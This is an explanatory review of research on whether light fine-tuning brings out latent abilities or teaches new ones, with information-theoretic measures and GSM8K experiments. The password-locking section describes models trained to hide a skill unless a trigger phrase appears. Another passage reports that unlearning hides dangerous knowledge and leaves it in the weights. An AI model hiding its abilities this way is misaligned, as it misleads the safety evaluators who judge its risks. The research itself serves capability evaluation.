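# When light fine-tuning brings out an ability a model already had, and when it creates a new one

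## What is being distinguished, and why it matters

Fine-tuning is further training of a machine-learning model after its main training. It usually takes far less computation and data than the main training, yet it can have a disproportionately large effect on the model's test scores. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning in such cases brings out an ability the model already had or gives it a new one. The disagreement matters for testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and for judging how fast AI is approaching human performance.

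In a hypothetical case, a language model answers 15 of 100 word problems correctly, while a group of adults averages 60. An engineer then trains the model for an afternoon on 1,000 worked solutions to other problems of the same kind, and its score rises to 80. We can't tell from these scores whether the model learned to solve word problems that afternoon or months earlier, during its main training. If it learned earlier, the afternoon's training did little more than get it to write out its working before answering.

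### The kinds of training involved

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, a network starts from random settings and learns to predict the next token across a vast body of general text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pre-trained the model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) on 14.8 trillion tokens. This stage produces the base model, and any later training is usually called post-training.

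Supervised fine-tuning continues training on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from checkable answers, the model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable, so no demonstrations are needed. Continued pre-training keeps the next-token task but narrows the text to one field, such as mathematics. Mid-training is similar. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as a stage between pre-training and post-training that uses reasoning and question-answering data.

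Low-rank adapters reduce the resources needed for any of these. The engineer freezes the base model's parameters (the adjustable numbers set in pre-training) and trains a small set of additional ones. These are typically less than 1 percent of the model's parameters, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026).

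### Elicitation and creation

Elicitation means making a model reliably show an ability it already had. Capability creation, or teaching, means training that gives a model an ability it could not show in practice before, however anyone prompted or sampled it. An ability is latent if the base model has it but ordinary prompting does not reveal it.

A language model assigns a nonzero probability to almost any sequence of tokens, so strictly speaking, a base model can already produce nearly any proof or novel. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore replaces strict possibility with "accessible support", the behaviours that a model can produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Training elicits a capability if it shifts probability among those behaviours and creates one if it enlarges the set.

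Shifting probability can have dramatic effects, as the mathematics of reinforcement learning makes plain. Developers often reward good answers while penalising the model for drifting away from its base version. For a prompt x and an answer y, the ideal outcome of such training is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/β)

where p₀ is the base model's probability for the answer, R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Every answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

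Suppose the base model gives the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the model now gives it roughly 96 percent of the time, even though the base model could already produce it. If the base model instead succeeds once in a billion attempts, the same training raises the rate only to about one in 45,000. A smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty, would raise it further in theory. In practice, training would first have to sample a correct attempt to reward, and Li and Liu point out that no optimiser can amplify behaviour that never appears.

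Some abilities are hard to classify. A long piece of reasoning may need so many unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes it. Training that adds a search procedure, outside tools or rewards for good partial steps may enable the model to complete it, and Li and Liu count that as creation. They also reject the common view that supervised fine-tuning elicits abilities and reinforcement learning creates them. Demonstrations from a stronger model can introduce behaviour that the base model would never have produced, while reinforcement learning under a tight penalty may only change how often the model produces behaviour it already had. The classification also depends on how many attempts are allowed, since an answer that is out of reach in ten attempts may be within reach in ten thousand.

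Researchers still disagree about how much of post-training is elicitation. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) claims that a small fine-tune teaches a model to format reasoning it already has, and that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that pre-training did not supply. The second claim is nearly true by definition, because eliciting a capability means drawing out one that is already there. The substantive claim that post-training does nothing except elicit needs evidence. In principle, it can do more. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical account of small networks in which fine-tuning adds a feature absent from pre-training and leaves the older ones intact. Whether large language models behave this way under light fine-tuning is an empirical question.

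### Why two scores cannot settle it

Testing a model before and after training is not enough to tell whether the training brought out an existing ability or created a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can start from the same score. The final scores can also match.

A capable model can score badly because the task is ambiguous. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all defensible replies to "What is 2 + 2?" A single example may be enough to show which kind of reply is wanted. A capable model can also score badly because its answer is in the wrong format. A grading program that looks for the words "The answer is" will mark a bare "4" wrong, but a model learns such conventions quickly. In both cases, the score rises steeply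 while the model's ability to do arithmetic stays the same.

The difference matters for safety testing. When a developer tests a model for help with a dangerous task and it scores low, the model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not yet have been prompted correctly. *Bits That Count*, a paper on measuring the two kinds of learning, stresses that these cases pose very different risks. Donoway and colleagues add that people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching a model a new one is harder.

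### Five tests and a control

Compute fraction is the easiest of the tests to calculate. It is the training compute of the modification divided by the training compute of the base model:

compute fraction = C(modification) / C(base model)

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The usual estimate for next-token training is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a stage that runs T tokens through a model with P parameters takes about 6 × P × T FLOP. When the base model and the modification have the same size, P cancels and the fraction reduces to a ratio of token counts. Reinforcement learning requires additional compute because the model must generate attempts before learning from them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) puts that generation at 2 FLOP per parameter per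 token, plus another 2 when a reference model also processes the text.

*How far can reasoning models scale*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much compute went into the reinforcement learning of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters. The training ran for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each. At a guessed 10,000 tokens per attempt, that comes to about 460 million tokens and 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01 percent of the compute used in pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, the same analysis puts the reinforcement learning at about 20 percent of pre-training. The two models went through the same kind of training, but their ratios of reinforcement learning compute to pre-training compute differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

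The fraction also depends on what is counted. DeepSeek's report lists 5,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) for post-training DeepSeek-V3 and 2,664,000 for pre-training it, a ratio of 0.19 percent. But the post-training drew on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 hours evidently leave out the training of those models. At the report's price of $2 an hour, 5,000 hours cost $10,000, while Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1 cost about $1 million.

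No agreed threshold separates light fine-tuning from heavy. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed published techniques and found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training, though further training on a cleaned body of scientific and mathematical text used about 10 percent. The typical share may rise, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning should take a larger share of compute as total budgets grow. Training an adapter with under 1 percent of the model's parameters does not necessarily use under 1 percent of the compute, because every token still passes through the whole model. If fine-tuning used only a tiny fraction of the original compute, it more plausibly elicited an existing ability,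 because so little training is unlikely to build a complex ability from nothing, but it might be enough to teach a simple new rule.

Data novelty is the extent to which the fine-tuning examples contain facts or methods that the pre-training text lacked. The source of the examples matters as much as their number. A set of 1,000 solutions from a stronger model can introduce unfamiliar methods. If the base model writes the 1,000 solutions itself and a checking program filters them, they add little information beyond which solutions passed the check.

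Information added is the number of bits that fine-tuning had to put into the model. Pointing to an existing ability should take far fewer bits than spelling out a new one. Donoway and colleagues and Vergara-Browne and colleagues have each formalized this idea.

Reachability by sampling tests whether the base model can solve a problem when given many attempts. It is measured by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the base model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time therefore has about a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Success at large k is evidence that fine-tuning made a rare behaviour common. This evidence is weak when guessing can produce the right answer. On a multiple-choice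 question with four options, random guessing succeeds at least once in 16 attempts about 99 percent of the time. Majority voting, which keeps the most common of many sampled answers, is a stricter test because the right answer must appear more often than any wrong one.

The last of the five tests is generalisation beyond the training data. If fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples improves performance on quite different problems, the broader ability must have come from somewhere else, probably the base model. A gain limited to problems like the training examples is more consistent with fine-tuning having taught the model a new ability, or with memorisation.

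Researchers can also run a from-scratch control, in which they give the same fine-tuning data to an untrained network of the same design. If the untrained network reaches a similar score, the data alone can teach the task. If it fails, pre-training contributed something, though that need not have been the ability under test. It may have been knowledge of English, or a starting point from which the new ability was easy to learn. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* shows in theory that pre-training can help a network generalise even when the task needs a feature that pre-training never produced. A failure therefore rules out the data alone as the explanation, but the fine-tuned model's ability could still come from either elicitation or creation.

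### Two readings of the same jump

The answer also changes how one interprets the speed of a crossing, which is when AI performance goes from a low human baseline to a high one. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test. Suppose that the base model in the invented case was finished in January and that the engineer fine-tuned it one afternoon in December. If the ability was latent, the model could already outdo the average adult in January. The eleven-month gap then reflects how long it took someone to find the right training, and the jump from 15 to 80 doesn't show how quickly the ability grew. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that latent capabilities have been discovered in numerous cases, sometimes long after a model's release. If the afternoon's training created the ability, the model went from well below the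 adult average to well above it in a few hours, and a forecaster should expect that other abilities that are absent today could arrive just as quickly and cheaply.

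## Experiments in which the answer is known in advance

With most fine-tuned models, nobody knows for certain what the base model could already do. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model a skill and then hiding it, or by making sure that a skill or fact never appeared in its training. They then fine-tune the model and measure how many examples it needs and whether the improvement extends to questions unlike those examples. If hidden and absent abilities behave differently in these experiments, the same differences count as evidence of whether other base models already had an ability before fine-tuning.

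### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, by default the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The models learned to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. Anyone who didn't know the password would see only the weak performance, even though the stronger ability was certainly there.

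The team locked four skills in models with about 7 billion parameters: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. On the first three, the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. The team then tried to restore each skill by fine-tuning without the password.

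On tasks that call for a long answer, fine-tuning on a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. MMLU needed a few hundred, possibly because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. One worked solution can't teach a model competition mathematics, so when one is enough, the model must already have had nearly all of the skill.

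Training on demonstrations from a single branch of mathematics, or a single level of difficulty, also restored performance on the other mathematics problems. Greenblatt and colleagues then locked one model on both programming and mathematics, and found that training on either helped restore the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, the amount of transfer varied by subject. A solved algebra problem contains no instruction in programming, so the transfer between mathematics and programming meets the generalisation test.

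The models may have been easy to unlock partly because of how the team locked them. On two of the four tasks, even training on the weak model's answers raised the score slightly, though too little to explain the main results. To test a deeper kind of lock, the team trained small networks to apply chains of simple functions to strings of digits. Some learned the functions first and the lock afterwards, while others learned the locked behaviour from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still only a small number. The team also cautions that its training had made the strong behaviour unusually prominent inside the main models. An ability hidden for some natural reason might take more examples to bring out.

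The models in these experiments already had every skill being tested. The experiments therefore show that a hidden ability can return after a handful of examples, but they can't show that a model without the ability would fail to learn it from equally few. Testing that requires models that never had the ability.

### Thin wrappers over older abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used fine-tuning to try to remove abilities, then checked what remained. In their main experiment, they pre-trained a small network to count a given letter in a string. In some versions, that letter was almost always *a*. They then fine-tuned the network to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning sets, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could score perfectly by counting the *a*s as before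 and adding one.

Networks that had rarely been trained to count *b* learned this shortcut, so they gave correct answers only when the pattern held. When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons (the network's individual computing units), the old skill of counting *a* improved and the score on the new task fell. They call the small added part a wrapper, because it changes how the network uses an older ability but leaves that ability largely intact.

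The team then retrained the networks on the original task to see how fast the old skill returned. Networks that had practised counting *b* more often in pre-training regained perfect scores on *a* within 100 to 1,000 training steps, while those that had rarely practised it took about 3,000. A comparison network, which had learned to count *b* in pre-training but had never learned to count *a*, took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step). The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is fairly small, so speed alone would be an unreliable way to classify a network with an unknown history.

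A second experiment used language models trained on simple children's stories. Some had learned to write plot twists in pre-training and were then fine-tuned to avoid them. A control model had seen no stories with twists in pre-training. The team trained all of the models to write twists and used another model to judge what share of their stories contained one. The table compares the control with a model that had gone through one of the suppression methods.

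| Training steps | Twists learned, then suppressed | Twists absent from pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models began and ended at similar levels, but the suppressed one improved much faster at first. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on very few stories, so the values are rough. Still, all six suppressed models reached at least 44 percent after 30 steps, although four of them started well above 12 percent.

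Fine-tuning can do more than add a wrapper. Jain and colleagues concluded that some of their networks learned to count *b* during fine-tuning. In a related set of models, a higher learning rate changed the underlying computation when the data offered no shortcut. How much fine-tuning changes a model therefore depends on the settings and on whether an existing ability already covers most of the new task.

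### Facts that the training data cannot supply

A test based on speed needs a cut-off, and there is no obvious place to put one. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by testing a model on facts that its fine-tuning data could not have taught it. They wanted to know whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only makes it harder to reach. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge, such as how to make weapons.

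Their test starts with a set of facts that are independent of one another. Knowing when one event took place, for example, doesn't help you work out whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The researchers apply an unlearning method to the whole set, then split the facts at random, fine-tuning the model on 628 of them and testing it on another 157. If the model now answers the 157 correctly, it can't have worked the answers out from the 628, which contain almost no information about them. The answers must still have been in its weights (its learned parameters), and the fine-tuning only reversed a general tendency not to give them.

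This reasoning fails if the facts are not independent, so Deeb and Roger built one set from randomly generated names and birth years. They took a model that had never learned any of these birth years, fine-tuned it on some of them, and tested it on the others. Its best score was 31.2 percent on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25 percent, so fine-tuning on some of the facts taught it almost nothing about the others.

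Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters. For knowledge the model had acquired in pre-training, the test brought accuracy back to at least 88 percent of what the original model achieved after the same fine-tuning, whichever method they had used. The methods had therefore hidden most of this knowledge rather than removed it. The birthdays, which the researchers had put into the model by fine-tuning, were easier to erase. After two of the three methods, the model recovered less than 35 percent of its accuracy, which is not much better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had stored the birthdays superficially, as the wrapper result would suggest, but they tried only one set of facts added by fine-tuning.

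They also checked that the test could detect facts they knew to be hidden. They trained birthdays into the first half of a network's layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of the birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35 percent. Fine-tuning on some of these suppressed birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83 percent.

A positive result is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge was already there. A negative result is weaker evidence that it was absent, because a model might store each hidden fact separately, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others. The test also works only when learning some facts does not help a model work out the others. Programming problems share methods, so practice on one set can teach a model to solve problems in another that it could not solve before.

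### Learning facts that are new

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) compared known and unknown facts within a single fine-tuning run. They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each factual question 170 times, using ten different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, which was the case for about 36 percent of the facts.

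The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its performance on test questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (complete passes through the training data), when it had learned most of the known facts in the training set but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, but this did not help it answer questions about unknown facts outside the training set. Accuracy on those never rose above 3.2 percent, whatever the mix of training facts. This supports the sorting method, because fine-tuning on other facts rarely enabled the model to produce facts it had failed to produce in 170 attempts.

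Learning new facts also damaged old knowledge. When Gekhman and colleagues trained the model on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 95.6 percent of questions about its best-known facts at peak performance, but only 55.8 percent by the end of training. They tested only one model, but later experiments found a similar pattern. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model learned the question-and-answer format within one or two epochs and reached 93 percent on known facts outside the training set. As it began to learn new facts, that score dropped by about 15 points. When the researchers left the new facts out of the training, the score stayed stable. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning on facts about new individuals quickly degraded what a model knew about earlier ones, while the model learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing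 old facts back into the training data only partly helped.

This kind of damage is some evidence that a model has learned something new, but it is not reliable. The letter-counting networks also seemed to lose an old skill that they still had.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured how much a trace of earlier knowledge speeds up learning. They used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue that gives each medical sign or symptom a code (ataxia is HP:0001251). They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 800 pairs of terms and codes, using low-rank adapters. The model's answers were correct for 2.8 percent of the codes before fine-tuning and 71.9 percent after 20 epochs.

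Before training, the researchers sampled 50 answers for each term and counted a code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was correct. The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn terms with latent knowledge and 11.4 to learn the others. Among the latent terms, those with correct codes in at least 10 percent of the samples took 1.0 epoch on average, while the rest took 3.4. The advantage remained after Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi allowed for how often the terms and codes appear in medical literature.

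The model still learned most of the terms for which it had shown no latent knowledge. The paper gives the share as 69.7 percent in one place and 60 percent in another, but either way, a small fine-tune taught the model hundreds of codes that it had failed to produce in 50 attempts at each. Some of these codes may have been present too faintly for 50 samples to find, but light fine-tuning can plausibly create arbitrary pairings like these. Learning speed distinguishes groups of facts better than it classifies individual ones, because the learning times overlap. The model learned terms without latent knowledge fastest around the fourth epoch, so a quickly learned code could easily have been new to it.

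What the model learned rarely carried over to other facts. In a second experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 codes from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for the functions of genes, and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. Only 22 of these became correct at any point, mostly among the roughly 40 for which the model had latent knowledge. The gain among the other 338 was negligible. As in the held-out-facts test, training on some facts brought out others mainly when the model already had latent knowledge of them.

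### When fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude from a failed fine-tune that a model lacks an ability. Some attempts to unlock the password-locked models failed, although the right password would have worked every time. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model whose answers were often wrong. The locked models came to outperform Llama 7B but stayed below their own hidden level, however many demonstrations they received. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference explanations restored only part of the skill, while fine-tuning on explanations written by the strong model restored nearly all of it. The reference explanations were good, but the locked model probably could not imitate them well.

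Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming skill but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and almost never produced a correct solution to reward. When the team locked a model to produce random tokens instead, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. Repeated sampling, which the pass@k evidence about reasoning models relies on, can also miss a skill when correct solutions are this rare. A model that almost never solves a problem under one kind of prompt may still solve it under another.

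Experiments with chess and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 suggest that the format of the training data can also make a fine-tune fail. There was good reason to think that this family of models could play chess. A note added to *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, when prompted correctly, makes consistently legal moves and plays at an Elo rating of about 1,800 to 2,000, the level of a strong club player. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) describes fine-tuning the chat version of GPT-3.5 to give the best next move in a game. One format presented the earlier moves in PGN, the standard notation for recording chess games. Another presented them as a conversation in which the user and the assistant took turns to move. Both formats described the game equally well, but the resulting models settled at very different levels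 of play.

The post was originally titled *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*. A reader objected that the evidence did not support this claim, since more training data might have closed the gap and the effect might be peculiar to GPT-3.5, which had probably seen a huge amount of chess in one particular notation. The reader proposed the narrower title that the post now has. The objection is a good reason not to assume that format matters this much for other models or skills, but it does not make a failed fine-tune better evidence that an ability is absent. If GPT-3.5 needed far more examples to play in an unfamiliar format, a tester with a small dataset in that format would still have underestimated how well it could play.

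## Grade-school arithmetic: counting the information that fine-tuning adds

The number of examples a fine-tune needs is a crude measure of how much it teaches the model, because one example may be a single letter and another a page of working. Several research groups have instead tried to count the bits of information that fine-tuning adds. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model already had the ability, fine-tuning should add few bits.

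### The GSM8K problems

Much of this work uses GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* because language models still struggled with multi-step reasoning. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. OpenAI, where the team worked, gave a test from the dataset to a small sample of children aged 9 to 12. They scored 60 percent, which is a rough human baseline.

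OpenAI's own system scored 55 percent on the same problems, nearly twice the score of a fine-tuned GPT-3. The system wrote 100 solutions to each problem and used a trained verifier, a model that judges solutions, to choose among them. The verifier can choose a correct solution only if one of the 100 is correct, so the model that wrote them must have produced a correct solution to at least 55 percent of the problems.

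GPT-3 still scored well below the children after fine-tuning on thousands of worked solutions. Newer base models beat the children's score after receiving far less information, so most of the difference must come from what happened before fine-tuning.

### The shortest program that solves the problems

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program can use a trained model, the definition becomes

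C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

where T is the task, δ is the target score, θ stands for the model's weights and P is a program with access to them. The weights cost nothing, and neither do standard programming libraries. The program has to contain everything else, such as instructions, worked examples or changes to the model's parameters. If a very short program reaches a high score, the model must be supplying nearly everything the task requires.

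The team searched for short programs in several ways. Some programs stored a prompt and placed it in front of every problem. Others stored training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering, or stored the parameters of an already trained adapter, usually at 16 bits each. The team compressed any stored text using the model's own predictions, so that a word to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A word with a probability of 50 percent takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten.

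The experiments used three openly available models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. Given only the problem, the pre-trained models solved 2.6 to 29.6 percent of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count this as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that models learn most of their knowledge in pre-training and that later training merely brings it out.

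Most of those 4,358 bits are ordinary code. The script for running a model with a stored prompt takes 3,704 bits, which would leave 654 for the prompt itself. The script for fine-tuning on stored examples takes 2,832 bits, which would leave 1,526 for the examples. Most of the shortest programs in the experiments used prompts, so the improvement may not have involved any fine-tuning. Either way, the program is far too small to hold the material needed to teach arithmetic.

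Further gains took much more information. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4 percent with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a single photograph from the ImageNet collection. That program was about 275 times as long as the one that had reached 72.2 percent, and even the largest programs did not improve on 78.4 percent by much. We can't tell from the program's length whether the extra bits taught the model something new or corrected many small habits that kept it from using what it knew.

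SmolLM3 needed far more information. Its score stopped improving only at about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each come to 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits, so the program evidently stored the whole fine-tuned model. The figure therefore need not mean that the model had to learn arithmetic almost from nothing. The training data amounts to only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, and a program that stored the data and exactly repeated the training would produce the same model at less than a thousandth of the length.

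All such estimates are upper bounds. Finding a program of 4,358 bits proves that the shortest one is no longer than that, but no general method can find the shortest program or prove that a shorter one does not exist. A small count is therefore much more informative than a large one. Olmo3-32B needed very little help to reach 72.2 percent, since 4,358 bits were enough, but SmolLM3 may have needed far fewer than the 5 × 10¹⁰ bits counted for it.

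### The same data without pre-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied their methods to a copy of Olmo3-7B with random parameters. This from-scratch control had the same design as the pre-trained version and the same large fine-tuning dataset, 395,000 examples from an expanded version of the GSM8K training set. Its best score was 1.1 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for the pre-trained version.

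The fine-tuning data alone therefore can't explain the 67.6 percent, though pre-training may have taught the model English rather than arithmetic. A model pre-trained on a lot of English but very little mathematics would be a closer comparison.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured models that had finished post-training. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits added little. They conclude that post-training makes strong performance much easier to reach. But the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included GSM8K training material, which they acknowledge could partly explain the result. SmolLM3 had also gone through 3.2 trillion tokens of mid-training after 8 trillion of pre-training, so the additional training was far from light.

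These results show why the starting point matters when counting bits. Once a model has learned to solve GSM8K problems, it needs almost no further information to solve them. A low count for a post-trained model therefore shows that the ability is present, but not which stage of training produced it.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure the information that a model absorbs during a fine-tuning run. They start from the model's loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The loss is also the number of bits needed to send that answer to someone who has the same model, using a code based on its predictions.

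Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice has 1,000 questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the first answer, encoded with the model's current predictions, and both of them train their copies on it. She then encodes the second answer with the updated model, and they continue in this way to the end. Bob finishes with the same fine-tuned model as Alice, and the total length of her messages is

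ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it.

Some of this cost would remain however well the model had learned the task, because even the final model is not certain of the answer to a new question. If its average loss on test questions is L, then n new answers would cost about n × L bits to send. Excess description length is the difference between the two totals:

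EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Each term is the model's loss on an example before training on it, minus the loss it would eventually reach. The sum is the information the model took from the answers and can use on new questions.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on 1,000 yes/no questions. Before training it guesses, so its loss is 1 bit per answer. After training the loss is 0.1 bits, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 93 percent. If the loss stays at 1 bit for the first 10 examples and then suddenly drops to 0.1, the excess description length is 10 × (1 − 0.1) = 9 bits. If the loss instead falls in a straight line over all 1,000 examples, the excess averages 0.45 bits per example and totals about 450 bits. The starting and final losses are the same in both cases, but the model absorbs 50 times as much information in the second.

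A single total can be misleading, which is clear if training stops after 100 examples. The table compares the two kinds of learning at that point and at the end of training.

| Examples | Sudden fall, total bits | Sudden fall, bits per example | Steady fall, total bits | Steady fall, bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.009 | 450 | 0.45 |

After 100 examples, the steady learner has the smaller total, but only because it has learned so little that its loss is still 0.91 bits. Donoway and colleagues therefore also look at how the bits per example change as the training set grows. The figure should fall from the start if fine-tuning brings out an existing ability, since later examples add little. It may rise at first if fine-tuning teaches a new one, because the model needs to see much of the material before it can generalise.

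The measure excludes memorisation by design. If the answers in the training set are random, the model can memorise them all without getting better at answering new questions, so its test loss stays the same and the excess description length is close to zero. For the same reason, a model that memorised hundreds of arbitrary medical codes, like the one in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment, would show almost no gain if the test used other codes. A very low count can therefore mean that the model learned many new things that didn't help with the test.

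Formatting can distort the count in the other direction. Learning to begin every reply with "The answer is" also helps a model predict new replies, so it adds to the total. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the words that contain the answer. This matters for GSM8K because its solutions are written in ordinary sentences, so a model trained on them has to learn a style of explanation as well as any arithmetic it lacks.

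Bits of excess description length are not directly comparable with bits of program length. In the invented example with the sudden fall, sending all 1,000 answers takes 109 bits, of which only 9 are excess. A program that stored the same examples would have to include all 109 bits and the questions, which Alice and Bob both had from the start.

### Evidence that prior knowledge lowers the count

Donoway and colleagues announce experiments that test these predictions, and *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, appears to report them. It found that when a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example can often bring out a large part of its maximum performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

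The most persuasive experiment changed what the model knew beforehand while keeping the task the same. According to Donoway and colleagues' summary, the researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, written with operator symbols, and then measured how much information it needed to learn a related task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the bits per example now followed the pattern expected of elicitation. Since the task had not changed, the difference must have come from the model's new knowledge. When the researchers shuffled the answers, the measured information fell to nearly zero, as expected from the theory.

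The same research found that adapters began to do noticeably worse than full fine-tuning, in which every parameter can change, once the information per trained parameter passed a certain level. This level was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for existing abilities and more than 1 bit for new ones. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report in *Physics of Language Models* that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which is not far from the level for new abilities. Adapters may therefore fail to teach new abilities when they start to run out of storage capacity. However, Donoway and colleagues describe their levels as empirical observations and say that the theory behind them is still unresolved.

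### Training very few parameters

Researchers can also limit the information that fine-tuning adds by allowing only a few parameters to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95 percent of the gap. The share recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across different kinds of task and several families of models.

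At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits. Because they are chosen at random, their positions in the network carry no information about the task. These counts are again upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might achieve the same result with fewer.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues reduced the number further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the directions in which each layer already transforms its inputs most strongly and mixes them using fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only a few settings that control the mixture, and many layers can share the same settings. Reinforcement learning on 13 settings, or 208 bits in total, raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 percent. With 120 settings, the score reached 95 percent.

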